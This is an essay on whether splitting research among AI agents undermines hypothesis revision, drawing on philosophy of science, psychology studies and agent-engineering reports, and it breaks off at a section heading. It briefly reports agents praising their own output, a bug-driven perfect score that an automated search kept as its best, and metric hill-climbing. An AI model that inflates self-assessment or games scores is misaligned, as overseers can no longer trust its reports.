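# Does splitting research across many AI agents break the loop of hypothesis revision?

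## How a hypothesis gets revised, and how research is divided among agents

Hypothesis revision is the step in research where a result changes what a researcher believes. When a prediction fails, the researcher drops the hypothesis, changes it, or finds a fault in the test. Researchers correct their errors largely through this step.

In the past few years, companies and universities have begun to delegate research to AI agents. An agent is a language model that repeatedly uses tools, such as code execution and search, and uses the results to decide what to do next. Many of these systems divide the work. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes a common design with separate components for planning, literature search, coding, analysis, criticism and communication. Such a system may have no owner, that is, no single reasoner, human or AI, who follows a hypothesis through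 every step and decides what a result means for it. Whether research still corrects itself without an owner is an open question.

### The revision loop

The loop begins with a hypothesis. The researcher derives a prediction from it, something that should happen if the hypothesis is true and probably would not happen otherwise. The researcher then runs a test whose outcome nobody yet knows, and the evidence raises or lowers their belief in the hypothesis. The cycle repeats until the researcher keeps, alters or drops the hypothesis.

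Machines have run the whole loop before. Adam, a laboratory robot that studied yeast genes, stored competing hypotheses in logical form. According to King, it chose experiments that would distinguish among them, carried out the experiments, and used the results to revise each hypothesis's probability.

With language models the loop is harder to see, because their beliefs are buried in long text. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, describe software that makes these beliefs explicit. Each hypothesis has a probability, which only evidence that passes a check can change. The agent may mark a hypothesis as supported at 0.8 or above and as refuted at 0.2 or below, and it shelves what it cannot test further. In one run, the agent was looking for the rule that governs how atoms arrange themselves in a family of simulated crystals. It proposed a textbook mechanism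 at 0.50, and the evidence lowered the probability to 0.14. It then proposed a refined version at 0.58, which fell to 0.18. These two refutations redirected the search toward an exception that the agent kept in its final rule.

### Why a failed prediction does not locate the error

A failed prediction carries less information than this account suggests. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher of science, argued in the early twentieth century that nobody can test a hypothesis in isolation. Every prediction also rests on auxiliary assumptions, such as that the instruments work, that the background theory holds, and that nothing outside the experiment interferes. The prediction follows from the hypothesis and these assumptions together, so its failure shows only that at least one of them is false. *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,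 quotes Duhem's statement of this difficulty, known as the Duhem problem: "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed."

Two episodes from astronomy show that no simple rule resolves it. When Uranus departed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that the solar system had seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth planet would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Astronomers then tried to explain a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing a planet called Vulcan, but no such planet existed. This time Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein's general relativity later explained the discrepancy.

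In computational research, many auxiliary assumptions concern code. *FIRE-Bench*, a 2026 benchmark in which agents try to rediscover published findings, therefore sorts errors by whether they occurred in planning, implementation, execution or analysis. A bug can make a good idea fail or a mediocre one look good. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a practical guide, describes an agent that ran out of memory and concluded that its method "doesn't scale". The code was building a large matrix it did not need, and once the agent fixed this, the method clearly beat the baseline. In *AIRA_2* (2026), an agent reported a prediction error of exactly 0.0, a perfect score, because its code mixed up text labels and numbers, and the automated search treated that solution as its best.

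### An invented example

In an invented case, a team suspects that a small language model learns more from the same text if easy passages come first than if the passages are shuffled. The question is realistic. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) shuffled the data from three of its better-performing ordered training runs and trained again, and the ordered versions still did better. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that ordering affected training stability in small models and that the effect shrank in larger ones.

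The invented team trains two copies of a small model, one on ordered text and one on shuffled text. It predicts that the ordered copy will make smaller errors on text neither copy has seen. The evaluation shows no gain. In this story the hypothesis is true, but the evaluation script mistakenly loads the shuffled model both times. The one clue is that the script prints the same error for both models, 3.412067, and two separately trained models would almost never match to six decimal places.

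The clue greatly changes what the team should believe. Suppose the team began with a probability of 0.6 for the hypothesis and 0.9 for a working evaluation, treated the two as independent, and expected a gain only if both held. The chance of seeing no gain was then 1 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.46. Without the clue, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of the hypothesis to (0.6 × 0.1) / 0.46, or about 0.13, which counts as refuted under Takahara and Mizoguchi's threshold. Someone who has noticed the matching digits can be almost certain that the evaluation is broken. A broken evaluation carries no information about the order of training data, so that person should keep the probability at about 0.6.

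A single owner who trained the models and read the output has everything needed to reach the second answer, including the clue and the authority to act on it. The owner could still miss the clue, since people and models often overlook unusual digits.

### Context, scaffolds and handoffs

For an AI agent, information is in the same place when it is in the same context, the text a model can take into account at one time. The context has a maximum length, and information outside it has no effect unless the agent looks it up or receives a summary of it.

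What enters the context depends on the scaffold, the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools, memory and working routine. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual routine, in which the scaffold formats a prompt, passes the model's requests to the right tools, appends the results to the history, and repeats until it reaches a stopping condition.

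A handoff passes work from one agent to another, usually as a written summary, files or code. Long tasks can require one even if the designer wanted a single agent. In a post on long-running coding agents, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes two ways to handle a context that fills up. Compaction summarises the earlier history so that the same agent can continue. A context reset starts a fresh agent with a note on the state of the work and the next steps, which works only if the note contains enough for the new agent to continue. Either procedure could shorten "3.412067 and 3.412067" to "no improvement" and lose the clue that the two numbers are identical. Because a single agent can lose a clue this way when it summarises its own work, the line between one agent and several is less clear than the line between one person and several.

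### Three ways of dividing research

**Division by stage** assigns different agents to different steps of work on the same hypothesis. *Agent Systems for Academic Research Automation* (Beneventano, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) maps research as ten stages, including literature search, hypothesis, study design, execution, analysis, interpretation, drafting and peer review, with an arrow from the later stages back to the earlier ones.

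In the invented example, one agent proposes the data-ordering hypothesis and another plans the test. A third runs the script and sees the matching digits, but it has no say over the hypothesis. Its job is to execute the plan and report the scores, so it passes on a table showing 3.41 for ordered data and 3.41 for shuffled. The analysis agent may decide what the result means, but it receives only the table, which looks like an ordinary null result. It concludes that order makes no difference, and the writing agent writes that up. A different handoff could have saved the project, for instance one that included the raw output and let the analysis agent send the work back. Beneventano and colleagues judge a split similarly, by whether it preserves what later stages need. They also point out that a paper's main claim has to reflect limitations discovered late.

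In **division by delegation**, a lead agent, or orchestrator, keeps the research question, assigns subtasks and combines the results. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes such a system, in which subagents search in parallel, each in its own context, and condense their findings for the lead agent.

Here the orchestrator is responsible for the data-ordering hypothesis throughout. It asks one subagent to train the models and another to evaluate them. The unrounded scores appear in the evaluating subagent's context, but its reply is "no improvement from ordering". The orchestrator could request the full output or order a second evaluation, but the reply gives it no reason to do either. What the subagent reports depends largely on how the orchestrator worded the request. According to Anthropic, a subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and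 sources, and clear boundaries. If the orchestrator had specified an output format that included unrounded scores, it would have received the clue.

*Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) recommends a more thorough remedy, in which agents share full traces of everything they did, because "actions carry implicit decisions". Rounding a score to two decimals is such a decision. Suppose also that a third subagent is testing another ordering with the same faulty script. Even if the evaluating subagent noticed the bug, it would still have to inform the third subagent, probably through the orchestrator. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) lists how one subagent can pass on a discovery that should change the others' work as an unsolved problem.

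**Division by hypothesis** makes each agent responsible for all the work on one hypothesis, and the agents share their results. For example, one agent studies data ordering, another tests whether removing duplicate passages helps, and a third tests an idea about the learning rate. The data-ordering agent trains its models, runs the evaluation and reads the output, so if it sees a clue, it has the authority to act on it, as the single human owner did.

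If that agent misses the clue, the shared results may still reveal the bug. Suppose all three agents use the same script and compare against the same shuffled model. Three unrelated ideas then all get an error of 3.412067, which is much harder to overlook than one matching pair. But if the agents post only verdicts and not the numbers, the record shows three failures that look independent but come from one bug. Mistakes that several checkers make together are called correlated errors, and they mean that the agents' agreement adds almost no evidence.

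Designers can add separate reviewers to any of these arrangements. One reason to do so is that agents tend to praise their own work. Anthropic found it far easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make an agent critical of its own output. In the data-ordering case, a reviewer who receives only the finished paper will find a clean null result and perhaps ask for a clearer introduction. A reviewer with the code could find the faulty line without seeing the digits. Beneventano and colleagues argue more generally that a reviewer can identify a claim that looks unsupported from the text alone, but needs the data or the code to establish that an experiment ran correctly. The reviewer also needs the power to reopen the hypothesis, or the objection ends up as a caveat in the discussion section.

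### Revising a belief, changing direction and improving a score

A system revises a hypothesis when it uses evidence to change the hypothesis or its estimate of how probable the hypothesis is. Doing something new after a bad result does not necessarily involve either change. In the example, revision would mean finding the bug, repeating the evaluation, and raising the probability of the data-ordering hypothesis once the gain appears.

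Changing direction means moving to other work. The team could abandon data ordering and start on learning rates without settling what the null result meant. In Anthropic's experiments with website design, an agent was told to refine its design if the scores were trending well and otherwise to switch to an entirely different look. On the tenth round of one run, it discarded a polished museum page and built a three-dimensional gallery. The result impressed the engineer, but the switch didn't involve a hypothesis. Direction can also change by accident. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sets out to study the theoretical limits of reasoning in language models and drifts, through a series of sensible steps, into work on benchmarks for prompt writing.

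The agents in *Automating ML for Science* (2026) receive eight high-end processors, a twelve-hour limit and the instruction to "hill-climb the metrics", which means raising scores chosen in advance. An agent with that goal could try fifty data orderings and keep the best one without finding out why it worked best. King similarly contrasts Adam, which worked from competing hypotheses, with its successor Eve, which screened drug compounds and put more weight on efficient search. According to *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026), most current automated research is driven by scores. It proposes separating exploration from validation and having a protected validator return a verdict, never a score that the search could optimise.

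Improving a score can be enough when checking is easy and exact. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik et al., 2026) notes that generating and scoring huge numbers of candidates has improved mathematical bounds on decades-old open problems. In biomedicine each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative, so a researcher has to learn more from each failure. A higher benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a system revises its hypotheses; the perfect 0.0 in *AIRA_2*, for example, would have counted as progress in its search.

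### Three views of division

One view is that dividing research among agents breaks revision, because the agent that finds a clue often isn't allowed to change the hypothesis. Another is that division improves revision, because agents with separate contexts pursue more alternatives and catch mistakes that the agent doing the work overlooks. A third is that the underlying model's ability matters more than how the agents are organised, which is consistent with what Ríos-García and colleagues found when they compared models and scaffolds.

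## The case that dividing research breaks revision

Revising a hypothesis for a good reason requires someone to notice a surprising detail, understand what it means for the hypothesis, and have the authority to act on it. In a divided project, one agent may see the detail, another may be able to interpret it, and a third may have the authority to change the hypothesis. Philosophers raised this worry about large human collaborations long before AI agents existed, and software engineers ran into a similar problem when they split coding tasks among agents. Neither group was writing about automated research, so the case has to draw on both.

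### Relying on evidence that someone else holds

Scientists mostly rely on evidence they have never seen. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, illustrates this with a particle physics paper that had 99 authors. William Bugg, one of the physicists, told Hardwig that making the equipment took about 50 person-years and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. The team then split into five groups by location, measured 300,000 interesting events in the photographs, and isolated 47 that involved the short-lived charmed particles they were studying. Many of the authors would not have known where a given number in the paper came from.

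All 99 were experimentalists. According to Hardwig, none of them could have undertaken "the theoretical revisions which might be required as a result of this experiment", although those revisions were a large part of the reason for doing it. Most theorists could not have run the experiment. Revision therefore depended on communication between the people who saw the data and the people who could change the theory.

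Hardwig describes this kind of dependence as a chain of five people. A knows one claim, m, and B knows another, n. C relies on A for m and infers o. D relies on B for n and on C for o, and infers p. E relies on D for p. Hardwig asks whether anybody in the chain knows p, since nobody has seen all the evidence for it.

Every claim in Hardwig's chain is true. Suppose the same chain describes the data-ordering project, but m, "the evaluation script works", is false. C relies on m to infer o, "ordering the text brought no gain". D combines o with n, "the training runs differed only in the order of the text", and infers p, "order makes no difference". If someone disputes p, D can recheck the inference from n and o and will find nothing wrong with it. The error is in m, and only A has seen the evidence about m.

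D could ask A, but Hardwig argues that an outsider who raises an objection has to let the expert judge whether it is a good one, because only the expert fully understands the methods. Scientists also rarely repeat each other's experiments unless "something seems fishy". A table that gives 3.41 for both models does not look fishy, so D has no particular reason to ask.

Hardwig thought it rational to rely on experts, because anyone who insisted on checking everything would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. He also suggested that a community can know something that none of its members knows individually, and he did not conclude that teamwork damages science. As a safeguard, after a few people had drafted the physicists' paper, the whole team met to argue about how they had analysed the data. Someone who had noticed an odd number could have raised it there in front of everyone else.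 A pipeline of agents that only passes work forward has no such meeting.

### Nobody who can vouch for the whole

The philosophers Rebecca Kukla, Bryce Huebner and Eric Winsberg are more pessimistic about large collaborations. They write about "radically collaborative" research, such as medical trials at many sites, high-energy physics and climate modelling. Habgood-Coote's *What's the Point of Authors?* describes this research as highly specialised work, spread over many institutions, with no central perspective from which anyone could bring it together. Kukla's *Author TBD* (2012) calls medical research of this kind "in an important sense unauthored".

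Their worry begins with standards of evidence. Each researcher has to decide how much evidence is enough, which depends partly on which mistakes they most want to avoid. Hundreds of collaborators may decide this differently, and readers of the final paper can't tell where they did. In a passage quoted in *Group Accountability Versus Justified Belief* (Freedman, 2015), the three philosophers doubt that "anyone can vouch for there being, somewhere or somehow, a coherent justificatory story" about how such a study reached its results. Similarly, in the data-ordering project, the agent that runs the evaluation might treat its job as done when the script finishes without an error message, while the analysis agent proceeds as if somebody has looked at the output.

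Habgood-Coote quotes their discussion of Gaspard de Prony, who employed political refugees and unemployed hairdressers to compute mathematical tables by repeated addition and subtraction. The number of workers does not trouble them, because Prony, perhaps together with the mathematicians who set the calculations, could still answer for the tables, "defending them if challenged, and revising them if necessary".

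Prony's project resembles division by delegation, and it suggests that delegation should be safe when the person delegating the work understands all of it. Prony controlled the method, and he understood every step he handed out because the steps were simple arithmetic. An orchestrator that receives the reply "no improvement from ordering" has the same authority to revise the hypothesis, but it lacks that understanding of the work, and the reply doesn't mention that there is a reason to keep the hypothesis.

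Bertolotti (2017), in *Science-Like Gossip, or Gossip-Like Science?*, argues that having someone accountable for each claim lets readers trace mistakes. If a paper is wrong because it relied on an earlier paper, readers can follow the error back to the earlier authors. When every claim has hundreds of contributors, tracing errors this way becomes hopeless, and the claim starts to resemble gossip that "everybody knows" and nobody in particular stands behind. Bertolotti is answering Søren Klausen, who, in Bertolotti's summary, holds that accountability is useful but that science can produce knowledge without it. Bertolotti does not condemn research with this many contributors on these grounds, and asks only that philosophers look harder before approving it.

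Freedman accepts that accountability is a problem for large research groups, but rejects a further argument that Kukla made alone. Kukla worried that relying on other people, who each set their own standard of evidence, could undermine the justification of any individual's beliefs. Freedman replies that someone who has enough evidence for their own purposes is justified in believing a source, even if the source turns out to be wrong. This is a fair defence of the individuals, but it also describes well how the data-ordering project failed. Each agent could have adequate reason to trust the one before it, and the paper would still be false.

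Making the group the author does not obviously help. In *Scientific Collaboration and Collective Knowledge*, Kasirzadeh reviews the three philosophers' chapter and points out that this only moves the difficulty to the relationship between the group and its members. Habgood-Coote thinks the three philosophers are half right, because there may be nobody who can defend a radically collaborative paper as a whole, but everyone who contributed can still receive credit for it. This settles a dispute about authorship but does not solve the problem of revision.

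Climate modelling tests whether people can still locate errors in something that no one person fully understands. A climate model combines many smaller models of things such as clouds, oceans and ice. Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, argue that scientists may be unable to say which parts are responsible when the whole model goes wrong, because the parts interact as the model runs. The model's development makes this Duhem problem worse, because modellers patch parts to work with what is already there, and later parts come to depend on the patches.

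In *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, O'Loughlin (2023) replies that climate scientists do locate such errors. At the National Center for Atmospheric Research in the United States, a model produced surface temperatures that were too high when scientists gave it new emissions data. They ran it nearly 300 times in different configurations and traced the main cause to the parts that simulate clouds. So the strongest claim, that nobody can trace an error to its source in such a system, is false. O'Loughlin agrees that diagnosis is hard, partly because knowledge of the models is dispersed among more and more experts. These scientists could also change the model and run it again, which an agent that receives only a table of scores cannot do.

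### The engineers' version

Walden Yan is a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (June 2025), he imagines a lead agent building a copy of Flappy Bird, a simple mobile game. One subagent misunderstands its part and makes a background that looks like Super Mario. Another makes a bird that moves nothing like the one in the game. A final agent then has to combine the background and the bird.

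Yan argues that sending both subagents the original request isn't enough, because the lead agent may also have talked with the user and looked things up before deciding how to split the work. So he wants agents to share full traces. Even full traces of the earlier work don't help with choices that two subagents make at the same time. The bird and the background could each be fine but have clashing styles, because neither subagent could see what the other was doing.

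Research involves many such choices. Suppose two subagents in the data-ordering project each train a model and choose different ways of splitting text into tokens, the units a language model reads. The models' error scores per token would not be comparable, although neither subagent did anything wrong. An analysis agent that saw only the scores could easily mistake the difference between them for an effect of ordering.

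Yan advised developers to rule out, by default, any design that ignores these problems, and to use one agent that works through the whole task in sequence. If the agent's history grows too long, another model can summarize the key details, events and decisions. He warned that this is "hard to get right". Summarizing is probably harder in research, since a detail may look trivial until a later result makes it important. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), a write-up of a session with Yan, compares splitting a task to a game of telephone.

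Yan also gives an example of engineers recombining deciding and doing. In 2024 many coding tools had a large model describe a change in words and a small model rewrite the file. The small model often made the wrong edit because the description was slightly ambiguous. By 2025 a single model more often did both. Yan wrote that having several agents work together in 2025 produced only fragile systems, because "the decision-making ends up being too dispersed" and the agents could not share enough context. He expected this to improve as agents became better at communicating with people.

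Cognition has since partly changed its position. In April 2026 Yan reported that the company was using several kinds of multi-agent system. In most, a single agent writes the code while other agents review it or give advice. A manager agent can also divide a larger job among child agents. Yan still saw little real use of many agents writing in parallel, and he called unstructured swarms "mostly a distraction".

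One newer finding contradicts his earlier advice to share everything. Cognition's review agent works best when it starts with no context from the agent that wrote the code. It finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes that Devin submits, about 58% of them severe. The coding agent, which knows the history of the work, then uses its knowledge of the user's instructions to decide which of the reported bugs to act on.

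The problems Yan described in April 2026 resemble those in the data-ordering project. Manager agents acted as if their child agents had information they had never been given. Child agents did not, by default, send back messages for the manager to pass on to the others, because their training had never required it. Cognition had to work on each problem separately and was still making improvements. This is one company's account of its own product, with no controlled comparison. It also concerns software, where the user usually knows what the program should do. In research, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so a wrong result is harder to recognise.

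### What a short message costs

In the data-ordering project, every step can be sound by its own standard, and the clue is still lost when an agent rounds the scores. The agent that has the clue cannot change the hypothesis, and the rounding keeps the clue from reaching the agent that can.

The cost of losing the clue can be worked out. The earlier calculation for this example assumed that a working evaluation is never wrong, which is too generous. Suppose instead that the hypothesis starts at 0.60 and that the script has a bug with probability 0.20, whether or not the hypothesis is true. Without a bug, the test fails with probability 0.05 if the hypothesis is true and 0.90 if it is false. With a bug, it fails with probability 0.90 either way. In 1,000 projects like this one, 492 tests would fail on average:

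| Failed tests | Hypothesis true | Hypothesis false | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script has a bug | 108 | 72 | 0.60 |
| Script has no bug | 24 | 288 | 0.08 |
| All failures | 132 | 360 | 0.27 |

The bottom row describes the situation of an agent that receives only the message "test failed". That agent should lower its probability for the hypothesis to 0.27. If it also receives a log that shows a bug in the test, it should keep the probability at 0.60, because a broken test gives no information about the hypothesis. If the log rules out a bug, it should lower the probability to 0.08.

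The agent at 0.27 has reasoned correctly from what it received, and it can't do better without the log. Its figure is a weighted average of 0.60, which applies if a bug caused the failed test, and 0.08, which applies if not. Bugs cause about 37% of failed tests. But the script in a given project either has a bug or doesn't, so someone with the log would hold 0.60 or 0.08, never 0.27. An agent that forgets that scripts can have bugs will go to 0.08.

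The harm depends on what the team does next. Suppose it drops every hypothesis whose probability falls below 0.5. With only the short message, it drops all 492, including 132 that are true. With the logs, it drops only the 312 whose scripts worked, including 24 that are true. It then repairs the other 180 scripts and retests those hypotheses, 108 of which are true.

A more patient team might count a hypothesis as refuted only at 0.2 or below, the threshold in Takahara and Mizoguchi's software. It would keep the hypothesis open at 0.27 and run the test again. If it uses the same script, any bug will still be there. A second failure should then lower the figure only to about 0.23, so the repeat adds very little evidence. An agent that treats the two failures as independent evidence will arrive at 0.08, the same figure as if someone had checked the log and found no bug.

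### What the argument assumes

The calculation assumes that the clue gets lost. If the agent that ran the script attaches its raw output, and the analysis agent reads it, dividing the work does no harm in this case. Better records might make this routine, and Cognition (2026) expects coding agents to become smarter when the codebase includes traces of earlier agents' work. Researchers can measure how far errors actually spread from one agent to the next, which cannot be determined from the calculation alone.

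It also assumes that an owner would have used the clue. Suppose an owner with the full log notices only half of the bugs, and so rescues 54 of the 108 true hypotheses. If handoffs lose the clue half the time, and whoever receives it is as observant as the owner, the divided team rescues 27. That is 27 fewer than the owner in 1,000 projects, a much smaller loss than 108. If the owner never reads the logs, division loses nothing, because the owner would not have rescued any hypotheses either.

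An AI owner may be especially likely to miss things. According to Yan, the fresh reviewer does so well because models make worse decisions as their context gets longer, and a coding agent builds up a lot of context over hours of work. An agent that has followed the data-ordering hypothesis from the start would have the matching digits somewhere in its context, among thousands of lines of other output.

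## The case that dividing research improves revision

People who have worked on a hypothesis for years may notice a clue that it is wrong but be reluctant to act on it, perhaps because they have defended the hypothesis in public or find it hard to imagine being wrong. The case for dividing research is that science corrects its errors mainly through other people, who have no attachment to the hypothesis and can test it or work on a rival. If that is right, leaving one reasoner in charge of a hypothesis from start to finish makes its mistakes less likely to be corrected.

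### How people test their own ideas

The best-known evidence comes from a number puzzle in Wason (1960), *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*. Wason told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule. The students wrote down other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

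A student who suspects the rule is "numbers going up by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24. Both sets fit the real rule, which is only that the numbers go up, and so would any other set that goes up by two. The student can discover the mistake only by trying a set that breaks the suspected rule but fits the real one, such as 1, 2, 3. Six students got the rule right at their first announcement, after trying eight sets on average. Another 22 got it wrong, after trying fewer than four on average, and one never announced a rule.

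Many of the 22 found the correct rule after Wason told them they were wrong. Thirteen made only one wrong announcement, and ten of these gave the correct rule at their next attempt. The other nine announced at least one more wrong rule. Three students just reworded a rule he had already rejected. Outside correction helped about half of those who needed it, but it came from someone who knew the answer. As Wason pointed out, in real life "there is no authority to pronounce judgement on inferences".

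In 1977 Clifford Mynatt, Michael Doherty and Ryan Tweney built a simulated research environment closer to a laboratory. Carruth (2008) describes the simulation in *Assessing impact of instruction treatments on positive test selection in hypothesis testing*. Participants fired particles across a computer screen containing triangles, squares and discs, some bright and some dim. The particles stopped near certain objects, and the participants had to work out which ones. The dim objects stopped the particles, but two opening screens suggested that the triangles did. Half the participants adopted the triangle hypothesis, and the researchers analysed how these 20 people chose their next tests.

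Each of the 20 participants saw ten pairs of possible experiments and picked the one in each pair that would better test the hypothesis. The researchers classed about 70% of the chosen experiments as confirming. They had told some participants to try to refute their hypothesis, some to confirm it, and some just to test it, but these instructions made no significant difference. A study of 20 people could easily miss a modest effect, but Carruth later tried six sets of instructions on 183 people and also found no effect on which tests they chose.

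These choices are weaker evidence of stubbornness than they look. Klayman and Ha (1987) argue in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* that people follow a general "positive test strategy" of checking cases where they expect the hypothesis to hold. Such checks can refute a hypothesis. If the real rule had been "numbers below 10", testing 8, 10, 12 would have exposed the mistake. In the particle task, anyone who fired at a bright triangle would have seen the particle pass it. The puzzle's opening example was also misleading. Carruth reports that when Van der Henst, Rossi and Schroyens made the opening numbers look random, 55% of participants succeeded, compared with 24% in the ordinary version.

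*When Falsification Fails*, by Garavan, Doherty and Mynatt, describes an experiment by Kevin Dunbar in which 20 people investigated simulated genes. Their training led them to expect that one gene switches another on, but the controlling genes worked by inhibition. At the end, 13 of the 20 still held the original hypothesis and three more kept parts of it. Those who failed had seen contrary results but elaborated the hypothesis to accommodate them, while those who succeeded made it their goal to explain the discrepancy.

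Teaching researchers to criticise their own ideas can backfire. Garavan and colleagues had 20 science students look for the laws of motion in a simulated universe. Students told to keep several hypotheses in mind and try to refute them did significantly worse than the others. In an earlier version of the task, the few people who readily gave up hypotheses after contrary evidence ended up further from the laws than when they began. Garavan and colleagues suspect that doing all this at once in a complex environment may be more than one person can manage.

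Dividing the work might solve this problem. One person could develop an idea for long enough to give it a fair chance while another looked for its faults or developed an alternative. A variation on the number puzzle gives this some support. Tweney and colleagues asked people to find two linked rules, one for the sets that fitted and one for the sets that did not, and 60% got the main rule right at their first announcement. People given this version made fewer attempts to refute a hypothesis than people given the other versions, but they had a second hypothesis to work on. They worked alone, so only the experiments with groups can show whether a second person has the same effect.

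### What happens when a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this claim in biomedical research. They identified 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, and compared their subfields with similar ones whose leading scientist was still alive.

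After a scientist died, their collaborators published less in the subfield and everyone else published more. In an earlier working paper, Azoulay and colleagues estimated the increase among non-collaborators at 8.6% on average. The new work came mainly from people outside the subfield, not from the dead scientist's established competitors. It drew on different earlier research and was disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

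Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the eminent scientists had used their influence over grants or journals to keep outsiders away. Outsiders seem instead to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure. Even after the scientist died, fewer outsiders entered subfields where the scientist's close collaborators could limit access to funding or publication. In the working paper, Azoulay and colleagues conclude that leading scientists "hold on to their exalted position a bit too long".

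This is good evidence that an influential person can hold back alternatives, but it does not show that the person's hypotheses were false or that the newcomers corrected them. The researchers measured publications, funding and citations, and warn against applying their findings to fields organised differently from the life sciences. They also note that earlier studies found little support for the idea that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary theories. A leader's effect on others may do more harm than the leader's own refusal to revise. AI agents have no careers to risk by challenging a leader, so that effect may be much weaker among them.

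### Why a community should spread its bets

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that a community can make poor use of its scientists even when each of them chooses sensibly. Suppose ten chemists want to discover the structure of a molecule and have two methods available. The better method has a 70% chance of working if all ten use it and a 68% chance if only eight do. The other method has a 20% chance if two chemists use it.

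If the methods succeed or fail independently, an eight-two split gives the community a 74.4% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.32 × 0.80). That is better than 70%, but if every chemist simply chooses the method more likely to work, nobody will try the second.

Kitcher suggested that ambition could correct this. Suppose a prize goes to one of the chemists who used the successful method, each with an equal chance of getting it. With all ten on the better method, each has roughly a 7% chance of winning. If one person working alone on the other method would have a 12% chance, somebody gains by switching. A second person then gains by joining, since the two would have about 10% each. A third would raise that method's chance of success only to, say, 24%, or 8% each, and can do slightly better by staying with the other seven. The chemists end up with the eight-two split although none of them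 was trying to help the community.

Stubbornness can help in the same way. An owner who defends a hypothesis for longer than the evidence justifies may keep open an option that everyone else has abandoned too early. So a community of biased owners can still revise its beliefs well, provided they do not all favour the same hypothesis.

### Why sharing results quickly can lose a true hypothesis

Communication can undo this division of effort. In Zollman's (2007) computer simulations of scientists who share experimental results, a community was sometimes more reliable when its members knew less about one another's results. However, the more reliable communities took longer to reach the right answer.

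In the model, each scientist repeatedly chooses between a familiar method, whose success rate everyone knows, and a new method, whose success rate is uncertain. Scientists use whichever method they currently believe is better, then update their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. Using the familiar method gives no information about the new one. If everyone returns to the familiar method when the new one is actually better, they get no more evidence about the new one and cannot correct their mistake.

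For example, suppose Ana, Ben and Carla train language models. They all know that shuffled text gives a good model in 50% of runs. They think ordered text gives one in either 60% or 40% of runs, and the true figure is 60%. Initially, Ana's probability that ordering is better is 0.55, Ben's is 0.65 and Carla's is 0.80. In each round, anyone whose probability is above 0.5 makes ten runs with ordered text. Under Bayes' rule, each good model from these runs multiplies the odds in favour of ordering by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each bad model divides them by 1.5.

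The first round is unlucky. Ana gets three good models, Ben five and Carla five, which makes 13 good and 17 bad. If everyone sees all the results, they each divide their odds by 1.5 four times. All three fall below 0.5 and go back to shuffling, so they lose a true hypothesis permanently.

Now suppose they communicate in a line, so that Ben exchanges results with both of the others but Ana and Carla do not hear from each other. Carla sees ten good models and ten bad ones, stays at 0.80, and keeps testing. She gets six good models in the second round and seven in the third.

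| Probability that ordering is better | Start | After round 1, everyone shares | After round 1, in a line | After round 2, in a line | After round 3, in a line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Ben | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Carla | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Carla's results persuade Ben to resume testing in the fourth round. If he gets seven good models, Ana returns to 0.55 and resumes testing too. The chance that all three give up after the first round is 4.8% if everyone shares and 2.4% if they communicate in a line. The drawback is that Ana uses the worse method for three rounds.

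Research on stomach ulcers followed a similar course. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria, probably because his stain did not show them well. Because the study was large and well known, most researchers stopped considering bacteria as a cause of ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the idea in the early 1980s and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005. Researchers had dropped a correct hypothesis because of a false auxiliary assumption, that Palmer's stain would reveal bacteria.

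Philosophers later reran Zollman's model with a wider range of settings and found that limiting communication helps only when learning is especially difficult, for instance when there are few scientists, each collects little data, and the methods are almost equally good. In easier cases, full sharing is about as reliable, and it is faster. Strong initial beliefs can also keep scientists from abandoning a method too early. But in a 2010 passage reproduced in Concept Cartography's online glossary entry *transient diversity*, Zollman warns that strong beliefs and limited communication together "make the diversity too stable", so the community is slow to settle on the better method.

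Keeping researchers ignorant of each other's results is therefore an inefficient way to protect a hypothesis. The group can instead assign someone to test it for a fixed period. If Carla had agreed in advance to test ordering for three rounds regardless of the results, and everyone had shared all their results, the same results would have brought Ana to 0.73, Ben to 0.81 and Carla to 0.90 after the third round. All three would have recovered, Ana a round sooner than in the line. Human scientists may resist such assignments, but a designer can instruct AI agents to carry them out.

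### Several agents in place of one

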